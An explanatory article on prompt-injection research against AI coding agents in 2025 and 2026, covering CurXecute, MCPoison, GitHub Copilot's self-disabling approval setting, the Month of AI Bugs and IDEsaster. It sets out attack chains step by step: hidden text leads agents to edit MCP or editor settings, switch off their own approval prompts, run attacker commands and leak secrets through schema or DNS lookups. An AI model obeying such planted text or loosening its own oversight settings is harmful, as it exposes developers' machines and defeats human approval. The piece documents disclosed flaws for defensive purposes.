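# IDEsaster and the 2025 research on attacks against AI coding agents

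## What was known about prompt injection before coding agents became a target?

In December 2025, the security researcher Ari Marzouk gave the name IDEsaster to a class of vulnerabilities in AI coding tools. An attacker exploits them by using text to take over the tool's language model and trigger ordinary features of the code editor to leak data or run code. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Marzouk found more than 30 such flaws over six months in products including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Windsurf. Marzouk works at Microsoft and previously worked at Salesforce, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber.

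### How a coding agent works

An integrated development environment (IDE) is a program in which developers write, run and test code. A coding agent is a language model that works in an IDE or a terminal and uses tools to complete programming tasks. Tools are functions that the surrounding software provides to the model, such as reading or editing a file, running a command or fetching a web page.

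A coding agent works in a loop. The developer asks for something, such as a fix for a failing test, and the software sends the model that request with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model responds with a tool call. The software runs the call and adds the result to the text the model has already received, and the model uses all of that text to choose its next call. One task can take hundreds of calls.

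The software may ask the developer to approve a tool call, or it may go ahead without asking, by setting or by default, which is known as auto-approval. Marzouk told Resilient Cyber that when the software asks every time, hundreds of requests wear developers down until they turn them off. The Hacker News notes that tools that Marzouk attacked automatically approve edits to files inside the open project by default.

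The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting an agent to outside services and tools, such as an issue tracker or a database. A CVE is an identifier in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, and 24 of Marzouk's findings have one.

### Instructions and data in one stream

In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, would abandon a translation task if the text contained a different instruction. A day later, the programmer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection". Willison (2022) pointed out in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* that companies were already building products by joining a fixed instruction to whatever a user typed and sending the result to the model as a single string. Anyone who controlled part of the string could try to override the rest.

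Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a flaw in which a program pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the input itself contains commands. Programs can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the input separately, so the database never interprets the input as a command. Willison hoped language models could similarly have one slot for instructions and another for data, but one OpenAI model already had two such slots, and injections in the data slot still worked. By April 2023 he had added a note calling the idea "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture.

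The reason is that a model receives all text as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A vendor can put markers around the user's request and around a retrieved file, and can train the model to give the request more weight. But that training produces only a tendency, whereas no input can change a database's separation of commands and values. Training the model to ignore every instruction in a file would not work either, because developers sometimes want an agent to follow such instructions, for example the setup steps in a project's documentation.

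Four days after the first post, Willison (2022) admitted in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, "I have no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection!" In a third post, he argued against the most popular proposal, which was to have a second model screen text for attacks. The screening model also reads the attacker's text, so the attacker can give it instructions as well. The first post had included an example by Marco Buono in which the injected text told the detector to report that nothing had happened, and the detector did so.

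In these early cases the attacker typed directly into the system. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, studied attacks in which the user is innocent and the hostile text is in content the model retrieves. They called this indirect prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's session and only has to leave text where the victim's model is likely to read it, such as in a web page, an email or a comment in a code library.

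Greshake and colleagues tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, with instructions hidden from readers of a web page. The chatbot followed them, in most cases for the rest of the conversation. Its filters blocked some instructions when a user typed them but not when they came from a page. They also built mock applications on GPT-4. In one, an email containing an injection caused an assistant to forward the injection to the user's contacts. In another, an injection that the assistant had saved to its memory took effect again in a later session. They compared having such a model process untrusted text to running untrusted code.

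Greshake and colleagues also tested GitHub Copilot, which in early 2023 only suggested completions for the code on screen. Instructions hidden in a comment inside an imported package could steer its suggestions, but the researchers found the attack "very sensitive to context" and much less effective in larger applications. They also conceded that a developer who imports a hostile package has already given its author a way to run code. An attacker could do little with a tool that only suggested text, and later attacks on coding tools depend heavily on abilities that Copilot did not yet have.

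In March 2025 the firm Pillar Security published an attack called the Rules File Backdoor. It targeted rule files, where a project keeps standing instructions for its coding agent, such as the preferred code style. Pillar hid extra instructions in a rule file using characters that models can read but people cannot see. The agents in Cursor and GitHub Copilot then included malicious code in what they generated. Because developers copy and share rule files, one poisoned file could reach many projects, though developers still had the chance to review the generated code.

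EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim disclosed in June 2025, removed the need for the victim to click on anything. Copilot is an assistant with access to a company's mail and documents. The attacker sent an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question on a related subject, it retrieved the email along with internal material, and the instructions led it to put private data into the address of an image. Loading the image sent the data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers.

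### The lethal trifecta on a developer's machine

EchoLeak fits a pattern that Willison (2025) described the same month in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An agent is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can then put instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent collect the private data and send it to the attacker. Willison distinguished prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which users talk a model out of its safety rules. A developer who confuses the two may dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor, even though the user is the victim.

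A developer's machine usually has all three ingredients. The private data include unpublished source code and the passwords and access keys for databases and cloud services. Untrusted content comes in with every downloaded library, bug report and documentation page. An agent that can run commands can generally send data out over the network, and Willison also counts loading an image or giving the user a link to click as ways to send data out.

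MCP makes it easy to create this combination by accident, because it encourages people to mix tools from different sources. Sometimes one tool is enough. GitHub's official MCP server could read both private code and public bug reports, which anyone can file, and it could leak the private code by opening pull requests (proposed code changes). Later in 2025, PromptArmor demonstrated the whole pattern in Google's Antigravity, an IDE built around an agent, in an attack that Willison wrote up. Hidden text in an online integration guide led the agent to collect credentials and code and send them to a malicious site through the agent's own browser.

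The trifecta describes data theft, which is only part of the danger for a coding agent. Untrusted content and the ability to write files are enough for another kind of attack, even if the agent has no access to secrets and no network connection. An attacker's text may lead the agent to change a file that another program on the machine will later execute or read for its settings. The attacker's commands then run with the developer's permissions, which security researchers call remote code execution, and they can do things the agent itself could not.

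Willison observed that vendors usually fixed trifecta attacks by closing the channel through which data escaped, but this does not undo changes the agent has already made to files. His advice that users avoid the combination is also hard to follow when they use an agent whose job is to read other people's code and edit files.

### How far the problem remains unsolved

By 2025 researchers had proposed many defences, often reporting failure rates near zero. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve of them in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, objected that defences were usually tested against a fixed list of known attacks, whereas a real attacker studies the defence and adjusts. Their attacks therefore ran in a loop, proposing a text, trying it on the defended system, scoring the outcome, keeping the best candidates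 and revising them. One version used a language model to write the revisions, another trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and a third relied on people.

Ten of the twelve defences dealt with prompt injection and two with jailbreaks. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences that restate or mark off the user's task had let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks, but the adaptive search succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. StruQ, another trained defence, is similar to the separate slots Willison had wished for. It failed in every case tested, often because the injected text imitated a system-level instruction. Of four filters that screen for attacks, the most resistant let 71% through.

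To test human attackers, Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. The participants beat every challenge. On a subset where human and automated attacks could be compared, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

These attackers had the advantage of watching the agent respond, and the automated search also received some filters' confidence scores, which someone planting text in a public repository would not see. However, anyone can install a commercial coding tool and rehearse attacks on it. The agent tasks simulated office work and travel booking, so the percentages do not carry over directly to programming. For coding agents too, though, a defence's success against old attacks is weak evidence that it will stop new ones. All twelve defences try to make a model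 resist an attack or a detector notice it, and none limits what an agent can do after an injection has succeeded.

Models have since become much more resistant to prompt injection. The figures below are for Anthropic's Claude models and come from tests by the security firm Gray Swan and from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it issues with each release. They are reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, an article by VentureBeat, and an analysis by the agency Digital Applied (2026).

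| Model and release | Test | Attack success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 4.7% at 1 attempt, 33.6% at 10, 63% at 100 | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Constrained coding environment | 0% in 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% at 1 attempt, 78.6% by the 200th | VentureBeat |
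| Fable 5, June 2026 | Coding, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% (Opus 4.8: 2.09%) | Digital Applied |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan, general test | 2.0% after 15 attempts (Opus 4.8: 5.5%) | The Decoder |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |

The trend has continued. In its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls the model its most robust to date on an external benchmark for indirect injection.

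Attack success rates can be compared safely only if they come from the same test. Opus 4.6 had a rate of zero on coding in February and the later Opus 4.8 had 2.09%, more likely because the test was harder than because the model was weaker. The number of attempts matters as much. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would have succeeded about 38% of the time within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred. The measured rate at a hundred attempts was 63%, which suggests that some scenarios resist almost any number of attempts while others fail quickly. Zero successes in 129 scenarios would be compatible with a true rate of about 2%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers try.

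Rates also vary between vendors. When Opus 4.5 came out, The Decoder reported attack rates as high as 92% for competitors such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. Companies and governments now work together to measure it. A public competition on indirect injection, described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), brought together Gray Swan and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and the British and American government institutes that test AI.

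As of late 2026, the best models for coding agents resist most injections, but a patient attacker still has some chance. How much an attacker gains from a rare success depends on how much the agent may do without asking, and that has been growing. Willison noted that during 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its subscription plans. In this mode, its agent Claude Code proceeds without asking at each step.

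## What did researchers find in individual coding tools in the summer of 2025?

When a coding agent has to ask the developer before each risky step, an attacker who has taken over its model still needs the developer to approve those steps. In August 2025, several researchers published attacks on tools that didn't ask for approval, asked too late, or let the agent turn off the approval requirement. Many of the attacks changed the agent's settings files, which control what it may do and which MCP servers it starts.

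An MCP server is often a small program on the developer's machine, and its entry in the settings includes the command that starts it. Anyone who can write an entry can choose a command for the machine to run.

### CurXecute

On 1 August the security company Aim, which had disclosed EchoLeak in June, published an attack on the code editor Cursor. In *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells*, Abu (2025) named the attack CurXecute and demonstrated it through the workplace chat service Slack.

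The victim is a developer who has connected Cursor to Slack through MCP. The attacker posts a message in a public channel, and the agent reads it when the developer later asks for a summary of recent messages. The message leads the agent to propose adding an entry containing the attacker's command to Cursor's MCP configuration file. Cursor saved proposed edits to disk without waiting for the developer's approval and started any new MCP entry as soon as it appeared in the file, so the command ran before the developer could reject the edit.

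Either behaviour alone would have done much less harm. If Cursor had waited for approval before saving the edit, the developer could have refused it, and if Cursor had asked before starting a new server, the saved edit would have had no immediate effect. Abu's command only created an empty file, but it ran with the developer's full permissions. The attack could also have used any other MCP server that brings in outside text instead of Slack, such as one for an issue tracker, a customer support inbox or a search engine.

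Aim reported the flaw to Cursor on 7 July. Cursor merged a patch the next day and released it in version 1.3 on 29 July.

Abu says version 1.3 fixed the flaw, while MITRE's CVE entry, *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), lists 1.3.9 and describes a somewhat different mechanism. According to the entry, Cursor asked for approval before the agent edited an existing dotfile (a hidden file that often holds settings) but not before it created a new one. An attacker could therefore have the agent create an MCP configuration file in any project that lacked one. Abu's attack instead edits the configuration file in the developer's home folder, which applies to every project.

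The catalogue has a nearly identical entry for another Cursor flaw, involving the editor's own settings files. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54130* (2025), a copy of that entry kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also gives 1.3.9 as the fixed version. Most likely, 1.3 stopped the attack Aim had demonstrated and 1.3.9 closed a wider gap in how Cursor treated new files. The accounts may differ because, as SC Media reported, Cursor had not yet published its advisory when Aim's post came out. The later version number is safer for users to rely on.

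### MCPoison

Four days after Aim's post, the security company Check Point published a second flaw in Cursor's handling of MCP. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) called it MCPoison in *CVE-2025-54136*. It affects developers who share a project with others.

When a developer opened a project, Cursor looked for MCP entries in the project's files and asked for approval the first time it found one. It linked the approval to the entry's name and did not check whether the command had changed since. An attacker with write access to the shared repository could add an entry with a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command. The new command ran without warning when the colleague next synchronised the project, and again each time they opened it. Charikov and colleagues used this to gain lasting remote access to a test machine.

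MCPoison needs no prompt injection. Cursor starts the changed command without involving its language model, so a model that resisted every injection would offer no protection. This ordinary mistake about trust could occur in any program that approves a command once and never checks it again.

MCPoison requires the attacker to have more access at the start than CurXecute does. Its severity score is 7.2 out of 10, against 8.6 for CurXecute, and the catalogue rates the privileges it requires as high, because a stranger cannot normally change a team's repository. Such access is less rare than it sounds, because an attacker may steal a team member's account or contribute to an open-source project for a while before attacking it.

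Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3. Cursor left the fix out of the release notes, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, triggered the approval prompt again. The fix still relies on the developer to read the changed command before approving it.

Security companies and the press treated the two flaws as a pair. Tenable's *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136*, which answers common questions about both, links them through Cursor's handling of MCP servers. It also helped that the flaws were disclosed in the same week and have consecutive CVE numbers.

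Attackers could also combine MCPoison with prompt injection. According to MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), an attacker who could write files on the victim's machine could exploit MCPoison without access to the repository. An agent that has obeyed an injection can write files, so in older versions of Cursor, an injection might have changed an entry that the developer had already approved.

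The same release dealt with a third weakness. Cursor's auto-approval mode, Auto-Run, let users list commands that the agent must not run without permission. SecurityWeek's *Several Vulnerabilities Patched in AI Code Editor Cursor* reported that the firm Backslash had found at least four ways around the list. Another firm, HiddenLayer, got past it with instructions hidden in a project's README, the introductory file that an agent tends to read first. Lists of forbidden commands are generally weak because there are many ways to write a command with the same effect.

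### How Copilot could turn off its own approval prompts

By 2025, GitHub Copilot had an agent mode that could edit files and run commands in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor. Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, noticed that it could create and change files in the open project without the user's approval and that it saved the changes immediately.

Rehberger then looked for VS Code features that depend on settings stored in the project folder. In *GitHub Copilot*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, he explained that one of these settings turned off all of Copilot's requests for confirmation. The setting was experimental but present in an ordinary installation.

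The attack chain, meaning the sequence of steps from the attacker's text to the harm, is short:

1. The attacker puts instructions in a source file, a web page, a bug report or anything else the agent will read.
2. The agent follows them and adds the setting to the project's settings file, creating the file if there isn't one.
3. Copilot immediately stops asking for approval.
4. The agent runs the attacker's command in the terminal.

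Copilot's approval step worked as designed for terminal commands. The mistake was letting the agent write files freely, including one that controlled the approval step. Rehberger first made the agent open the computer's calculator, a common harmless way to show that an attack works, and then had it download malware that put the machine under remote control. He also tried writing instructions in invisible characters, which worked several times but was unreliable because models often refused the instructions and VS Code usually displayed a warning about the characters.

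Rehberger reported the flaw to Microsoft on 29 June. Microsoft reproduced it and asked some questions, then replied a few weeks later that it was already tracking the issue. It released a fix for the flaw, numbered CVE-2025-53773, on 12 August.

At least two other people had found the same flaw, including Markus Vervier of the firm Persistent Security, who reported it in June. Persistent Security's *Part III* describes a version in which the instructions are in a README and take effect when a developer asks Copilot to review the code. The firm's attack worked with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which suggests that the weakness was in the tool and not in one model's training. GitLab's coding assistant was also vulnerable, and GitLab fixed it before opening its agent platform to the public.

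Rehberger also credited Ari Marzouk, who "seems to also have discovered it in parallel". Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) lists all three as finders in its 8 September version. Marzouk therefore shares credit for one of the summer's best-known findings, and was working on this kind of attack at least three months before he announced IDEsaster.

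Microsoft's advisory lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, but Rehberger and Persistent Security both demonstrated the flaw in VS Code, which is a different program. A security team that searched the advisory for VS Code could have missed the flaw.

When Microsoft asked for more information, Rehberger looked again and found other files that the agent could write with similar results. These included the MCP configuration and the tasks file, where VS Code keeps commands for jobs such as building and testing a project. The tasks file belongs to the base IDE, the editor that an AI coding tool is built on or installed into, and is useful even without an agent. Rehberger later added that many developers run several agents in one project, so one agent could loosen another's settings. He recommended that a person approve every file change before the tool saves it.

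GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin reached a similar view after testing Copilot, The Stack reported. He found that Claude Sonnet 4 was the hardest model to trick, but he could still do it reliably. He concluded that users would have to keep confirming actions for the time being.

### The Month of AI Bugs

The Copilot post was the twelfth in a series that Rehberger published through August. Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) states that the project aims to raise awareness of security flaws in coding agents and draw attention to vendors that do not respond to reports.

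Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts. They cover tools that run on the developer's machine, including Cursor, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Windsurf, Cline, Amp, Amazon Q Developer and Amazon's Kiro. They also cover agents that run on a vendor's servers, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Jules, Devin and Manus. A few cover other products, such as ChatGPT and an MCP server from Anthropic that gives agents access to files.

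The same few weaknesses recur throughout the posts. Many describe data exfiltration, the sending of private data to an attacker. Claude Code, for example, asked for approval before running most commands, but not those on a list of commands classed as harmless. Some of these looked up internet domain names. A lookup sends the name to whoever runs the domain, so an attacker who owns a domain can receive secrets that the agent has written into the name. Amazon Q Developer had the same flaw. In Cursor, data could leak through images embedded in diagrams.

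Other posts describe agents that ran an attacker's commands directly, or that first changed their own settings to make this possible. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* reports that Amp, then a Sourcegraph product, could approve new commands for itself or add an MCP server. Kiro could do much the same.

Rehberger summarised the pattern as the "AI Kill Chain", which has three stages. First, a prompt injection reaches the model. The agent then becomes a "confused deputy", a program that uses its legitimate powers on behalf of someone who lacks them. Finally, the agent calls a tool without a person's approval. Unlike Willison's lethal trifecta, the kill chain also covers attacks that run commands or change files. The approval step is the obvious place to stop an attack, which is why agents that can rewrite their own approval rules are so dangerous.

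*Agentic ProbLLMs*, a conference paper published in February 2026, formally describes the kill chain and reports more than two dozen previously unknown vulnerabilities. It criticizes vendors for relying on the model's output as a security control, for isolating agents poorly from the rest of the machine and, in some products, for not requiring any human approval. It also warns of a "normalization of deviance", in which an industry gets used to an unsafe practice because nothing terrible has happened yet.

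The posts show that attacks were possible but give little idea of how often they would succeed, because Rehberger chose the targets and published what worked. He noted in *Agentic ProbLLMs* (Rehberger, 2025), the slides for a December talk, that Devin often refused an attack contained in a single web page, but that an attack split across two pages consistently worked. The existence of the flaws is well supported, since several vendors confirmed and fixed them and other researchers found some of them independently.

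### Uneven responses from vendors

Vendors' responses ranged from a fix within two weeks to months of silence. The table gives examples from Rehberger's posts and slides, including the Devin case from Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action* (2025).

| Tool | What an attacker could do | Reported | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini models, used in Jules | Hide instructions in invisible characters | February 2024 | Google had not fixed the models by December 2025 |
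| Devin | Expose the agent's files to the internet | 6 April 2025 | Cognition, its maker, acknowledged the report but left questions about a fix unanswered for over 120 days |
| Claude Code | Leak data through domain lookups | 26 May 2025 | Anthropic fixed it by 6 June and it received a CVE |
| GitHub Copilot | Turn off approval and run commands | 29 June 2025 | Microsoft fixed it on 12 August and issued a CVE |
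| Amazon Q Developer | Run commands through a file-search tool | 5 July 2025 | Amazon fixed it on 17 July without a CVE |

The number of CVEs is a poor measure of how many flaws there were. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* points out that the flaw in Amazon's tool had the same impact as the one in Copilot, but only the Copilot flaw has a CVE number.

Vendors and researchers also disagreed about how serious a flaw was. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud division, described the Kiro flaw in a security bulletin as requiring "local system access to inject instructions". That would make the flaw minor, because an attacker with such access can already do a lot of damage. Rehberger wrote in Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* that the instructions could arrive in source code, an uploaded image or the result of a tool call. If so, an attacker doesn't need access to the machine and only has to get the agent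 to read the instructions. Rehberger nevertheless praised Amazon for fixing the flaw quickly.

Halfway through the month, *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) summarised the first fifteen posts and called them a "fantastic and horrifying demonstration" of how common these flaws still were. An "alarming number" of the flaws were still unfixed after the 90 or 120 days that researchers usually allow. Willison thought that fixing most of these would have made the tools much less useful, and concluded that some of the systems were "simply insecure as designed". In 2022 he had warned that some systems perhaps should not exist until someone found a robust solution, and he now wrote that they seemed to have been built anyway.

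His explanation fits Devin and Jules, which are meant to work alone with broad internet access. It fits the settings attacks less well, because an agent rarely needs to change its own permissions to fix a bug, and Cursor, Microsoft, Sourcegraph and Amazon all patched such vulnerabilities within about six weeks of a report.

### The same weakness in different products

CurXecute and the attacks on Copilot, Amp and Kiro work in much the same way. The agent can write to a file before anyone approves the change, the file controls what may run, and the tool applies the new contents immediately. In his December slides, Rehberger called agents that can modify their own configuration "a common flaw" and named Copilot, Kiro and Amp. MCPoison is only partly similar because a person changes the file and the tool wrongly trusts the new contents.

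The attacks on Copilot and Amp and the Cursor flaw recorded as CVE-2025-54130 all involved VS Code's settings file, which Cursor inherited because it is built on VS Code. The three vendors fixed their products separately, and each fix protected only that vendor's users.

Even within one product, a fix did not always prevent a similar attack later. In July 2026 the security company Intezer (2026) published an attack on Kiro that closely resembles CurXecute. A developer asks Kiro to read a web page and approves the request. Hidden instructions on the page lead the agent to add an entry to the MCP configuration in the developer's home folder, and Kiro starts the new server automatically. Amazon had fixed a flaw involving Kiro's MCP settings almost a year earlier. One of Rehberger's suggestions then was to move sensitive options out of the project and into the user's profile, but this offers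 little protection if the agent can write there too.

Rehberger's last post in August described AgentHopper, a proof-of-concept virus that spread through code repositories when developers asked an agent to look at infected code. It needed separate instructions for Copilot, Amp, Amazon Q and Kiro because each tool had its own exploit. The tasks file that Rehberger had mentioned to Microsoft offered a more general method of attack, since tools built on VS Code inherit that feature, but his Copilot post did not test it across those tools.

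## What did IDEsaster add to these findings?

Marzouk's IDEsaster post of December 2025 focused on features of the base IDE, such as the tasks file, rather than features of the agent. He argued that an agent can trigger these features just by writing files, so one attack can work in every tool that uses the same editor. Vulnerability records for three products support this. They also show that parts of the technique were public months earlier, but they don't show how many of his 30 or more findings used it.

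### Three older attack chains and a new one

Marzouk sorts earlier attacks on coding agents into three chains, each of which starts with a prompt injection:

- **Vulnerable tools.** The agent uses a tool that has a flaw of its own, such as a search tool that reads files the user has put off limits.
- **Agent settings.** The agent uses a tool that works as intended, such as one for editing files, to change its own settings.
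- **Both together.** The agent uses a flawed tool to change its settings.

In the attack chain that IDEsaster presents as new, the agent uses its tools to trigger a feature of the base IDE. The agent writes a file, and the editor reacts as if the developer had written it. The attack doesn't require a faulty tool or a change to the agent's settings.

CurXecute is an agent-settings attack because it adds an entry to Cursor's MCP configuration. Rehberger's attack on Copilot is one too, because the setting he changed controlled Copilot's approval prompts, even though that setting was in VS Code's settings file. MCPoison fits the scheme poorly because Check Point's version needs no prompt injection.

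Marzouk studied the impact of prompt injections rather than the injection step because, as he said in an interview in AI Cyber's *Winter 2026 Issue* (2026), "Prompt injections are there and we can't entirely prevent them at this point." His case studies therefore start from an agent that already obeys the attacker, and they don't measure how often an attacker would get that far. This choice has an advantage because success rates for injection change with every new model, while an editor feature works the same way whichever model is running.

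### The three case studies

The first case study leaks data through a schema lookup. A file in JSON, a common text format for data, can give the web address of a schema, which describes what the file should contain. The editor fetches the schema to check the file. In the attack, the agent reads a secret and writes a JSON file whose schema address is on the attacker's server and contains the secret. When the editor requests that address, it sends the secret to the attacker. According to *CVE-2025-49150 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, Cursor had these lookups on by default before version 0.51.0 and did not ask the user to confirm them.

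Requiring approval for file changes doesn't prevent this leak. Marzouk found that the request went out while the developer was still previewing the change, so rejecting the change would be too late. The editor probably sends the request this early because it has to load the proposed text to display it. Resilient Cyber also notes that the leak worked with previews and approvals switched on.

In the second case study, the agent changes an editor setting that gives the location of an outside program. Editors use these programs for many jobs, including checking the syntax of code in the PHP language. The agent points the setting at a malicious program and then creates a PHP file, which makes the editor run that program. A similar attack on JetBrains editors replaces the program that the editor runs for Git, the version-control system.

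The attack in the third case study bypasses a block on editing the settings file. VS Code normally keeps a project's settings in a fixed folder, but when a developer has several folders open together, it uses a workspace file, which can have any name and location. If a tool protects only the settings folder, the agent can still edit this file. VS Code also creates a workspace file automatically in some sessions, as NVD's *CVE-2025-61590 Detail* explains for Cursor.

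The Hacker News lists the affected products for each case study. The dates in the table are when each CVE became public in 2025.

| Product | Schema lookup | Editor settings | Workspace files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | CVE-2025-49150, 11 June | CVE-2025-54130, 4 August | CVE-2025-61590, 3 October |
| Roo Code | CVE-2025-53097, 27 June | CVE-2025-53536, 7 July | CVE-2025-58372, 5 September |
| GitHub Copilot | Affected, no CVE | CVE-2025-53773, 12 August | CVE-2025-64660, 20 November |
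| JetBrains Junie | CVE-2025-58335, 28 August | – | – |
| Zed | – | CVE-2025-55012, 11 August | – |
| Kiro | Affected, no CVE | – | – |
| Claude Code | Security warning | Security warning | – |

The settings and workspace attacks work only if the agent can write files without approval, which is a common default for files inside the project. Copilot wrote such files freely, and Cursor mostly did too. Roo Code, an agent installed in VS Code, did not auto-approve writes by default, according to its own advisory (Roo Code, 2025).

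AI Cyber describes all three attacks as working "without user interaction", which is true only in a narrow sense. For the workspace flaw in Copilot, Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) states that the developer must first trust the malicious file and ask Copilot for help. Developers routinely do both, but opening unfamiliar projects in VS Code's restricted mode would give them some protection.

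### One README against three patches

Roo Code's patches show why fixing one file at a time works badly. Suppose a developer lets Roo Code write files without asking and asks it to set up a project downloaded from the internet. The project's README contains an attacker's instructions.

At first, the README could tell the agent to add an MCP entry containing the attacker's command. Roo Code stopped this in version 3.20.3, released in June 2025. NVD's *CVE-2025-53098 Detail* explains that the agent then had to ask before writing to Roo Code's own configuration files, unless the developer had granted a separate permission to do so.

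The attacker can rewrite the README so that the agent changes the editor's PHP setting instead. The June patch doesn't prevent this, because the agent never touches Roo Code's configuration. In July, version 3.22.6 began requiring the extra permission for changes to VS Code's settings folder as well.

The next README puts the same setting in a workspace file, outside the protected folder. NVD's *CVE-2025-58372 Detail* confirms that Roo Code did not protect workspace files in the same way. An attacker could also use the file to add tasks that would run when the developer next opened the workspace. Version 3.26.0 fixed this vulnerability by early September.

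Even then, instructions in the README could make the agent write an ordinary JSON file with a schema address. Roo Code had responded to that attack in June, but according to NVD's *CVE-2025-53097 Detail*, the fix only stopped the agent's search tool from reading files outside the project. VS Code still looked up schemas by default, so secrets inside the project remained at risk unless the developer turned the lookup off.

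Each patch protected one more location that could be written to, but the editor still trusted whatever it found elsewhere. The vendors of Cursor and Copilot both protected the settings file in the summer, then had to protect workspace files in the autumn. NVD calls the Cursor workspace flaw a bypass of the earlier fix, and Marzouk made the same point about Copilot in a social media post of 27 November, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-64660* (2025).

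Roo Code's workspace flaw was public four weeks before Cursor's and eleven weeks before Copilot's. All three products get the workspace feature from VS Code, so anyone who read about the flaw in September had a good idea of what to try on the other two. This is the best evidence for Marzouk's argument about shared editors. The argument applies less directly to Junie and Zed, which have different base IDEs. An attacker would have to find a suitable feature in each, so the attack is "universal" across those editors only as a general approach.

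### How new was the chain?

Marzouk's own claim is cautious. He wrote that the chain was new only "as far as I know".

There are two reasons to doubt even that. IDEsaster's case study on editor settings cites CVE-2025-53773 for Copilot, which Rehberger had written about on Embrace The Red in August. In the same post, Rehberger also named the tasks file, which is a feature of the base IDE.

Marzouk replies that editor settings differ from agent settings because they affect every tool built on the editor. This is a fair answer about Rehberger's main attack, since turning off Copilot's approval prompts doesn't affect Roo Code, while a setting that controls which program VS Code runs exposes any tool running in VS Code. But the reply doesn't cover the tasks file, which meets Marzouk's own definition of the new chain. Rehberger had seen that possibility, though he did not develop it.

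Marzouk was probably working on base IDE features as early as anyone, and earlier than the December announcement suggests. His case studies include the schema flaw in Cursor, which became public seven weeks before CurXecute, and the editor settings flaw in Roo Code, whose advisory came out five weeks before Rehberger's Copilot post. Microsoft also credits him as one of the finders of the Copilot flaw. By December, however, the technique itself had been public for half a year.

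He told AI Cyber that the most shocking discovery was that adding an agent made something vulnerable that had not been before. That describes the schema lookup well. An attacker could always have put a schema address in a project, but could not have added the victim's secrets to it without an agent to read the victim's files. It is less true of editor settings, because a stranger's project could already contain settings that run programs, which is why VS Code had a restricted mode. The difference with an agent is that it can write those settings after the developer has decided to trust the project.

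In December, Marzouk added a general account of the problem and tests of it on many products. A vendor that read only about Rehberger's Copilot attack might have protected only the approval setting. Marzouk's account implies that vendors should review every editor feature that reacts to a file.

### What the numbers include

The figures of more than 30 vulnerabilities and 24 CVEs cover both known techniques and the new chain, and Marzouk does not say how many belong to each. His case studies list ten CVEs, one of which another researcher found. That leaves at least 14 of the 24 that he does not assign to a chain.

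Some of Marzouk's findings were certainly of the older kinds. *Potential Remote Code Execution via Model Context Protocol*, a summary of the June advisory on Roo Code's MCP configuration, credits MaccariTA, Marzouk's online name, with finding a flaw that allows an agent-settings attack. Marzouk also told AI Cyber that command injections were the most common type he found. The term usually means that a program builds a command out of text the attacker controls, which would put these flaws in the vulnerable-tools chain. But vendors use the term loosely, and Microsoft also classifies the Copilot settings flaw as command injection.

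The public records clearly describe a base IDE feature for only six of the ten CVEs in the case studies, the three in Cursor and the three in Roo Code. For Junie, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58335* (2025) mentions only the agent's project search. For Zed, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55012* (2025) refers to a "project-specific configuration file" without saying what it configures. Microsoft's two Copilot advisories name no editor feature. Marzouk may well be right about all four, since vendors often describe a flaw by the part they repaired, but a reader could not tell from the records alone that these flaws belong to one class.

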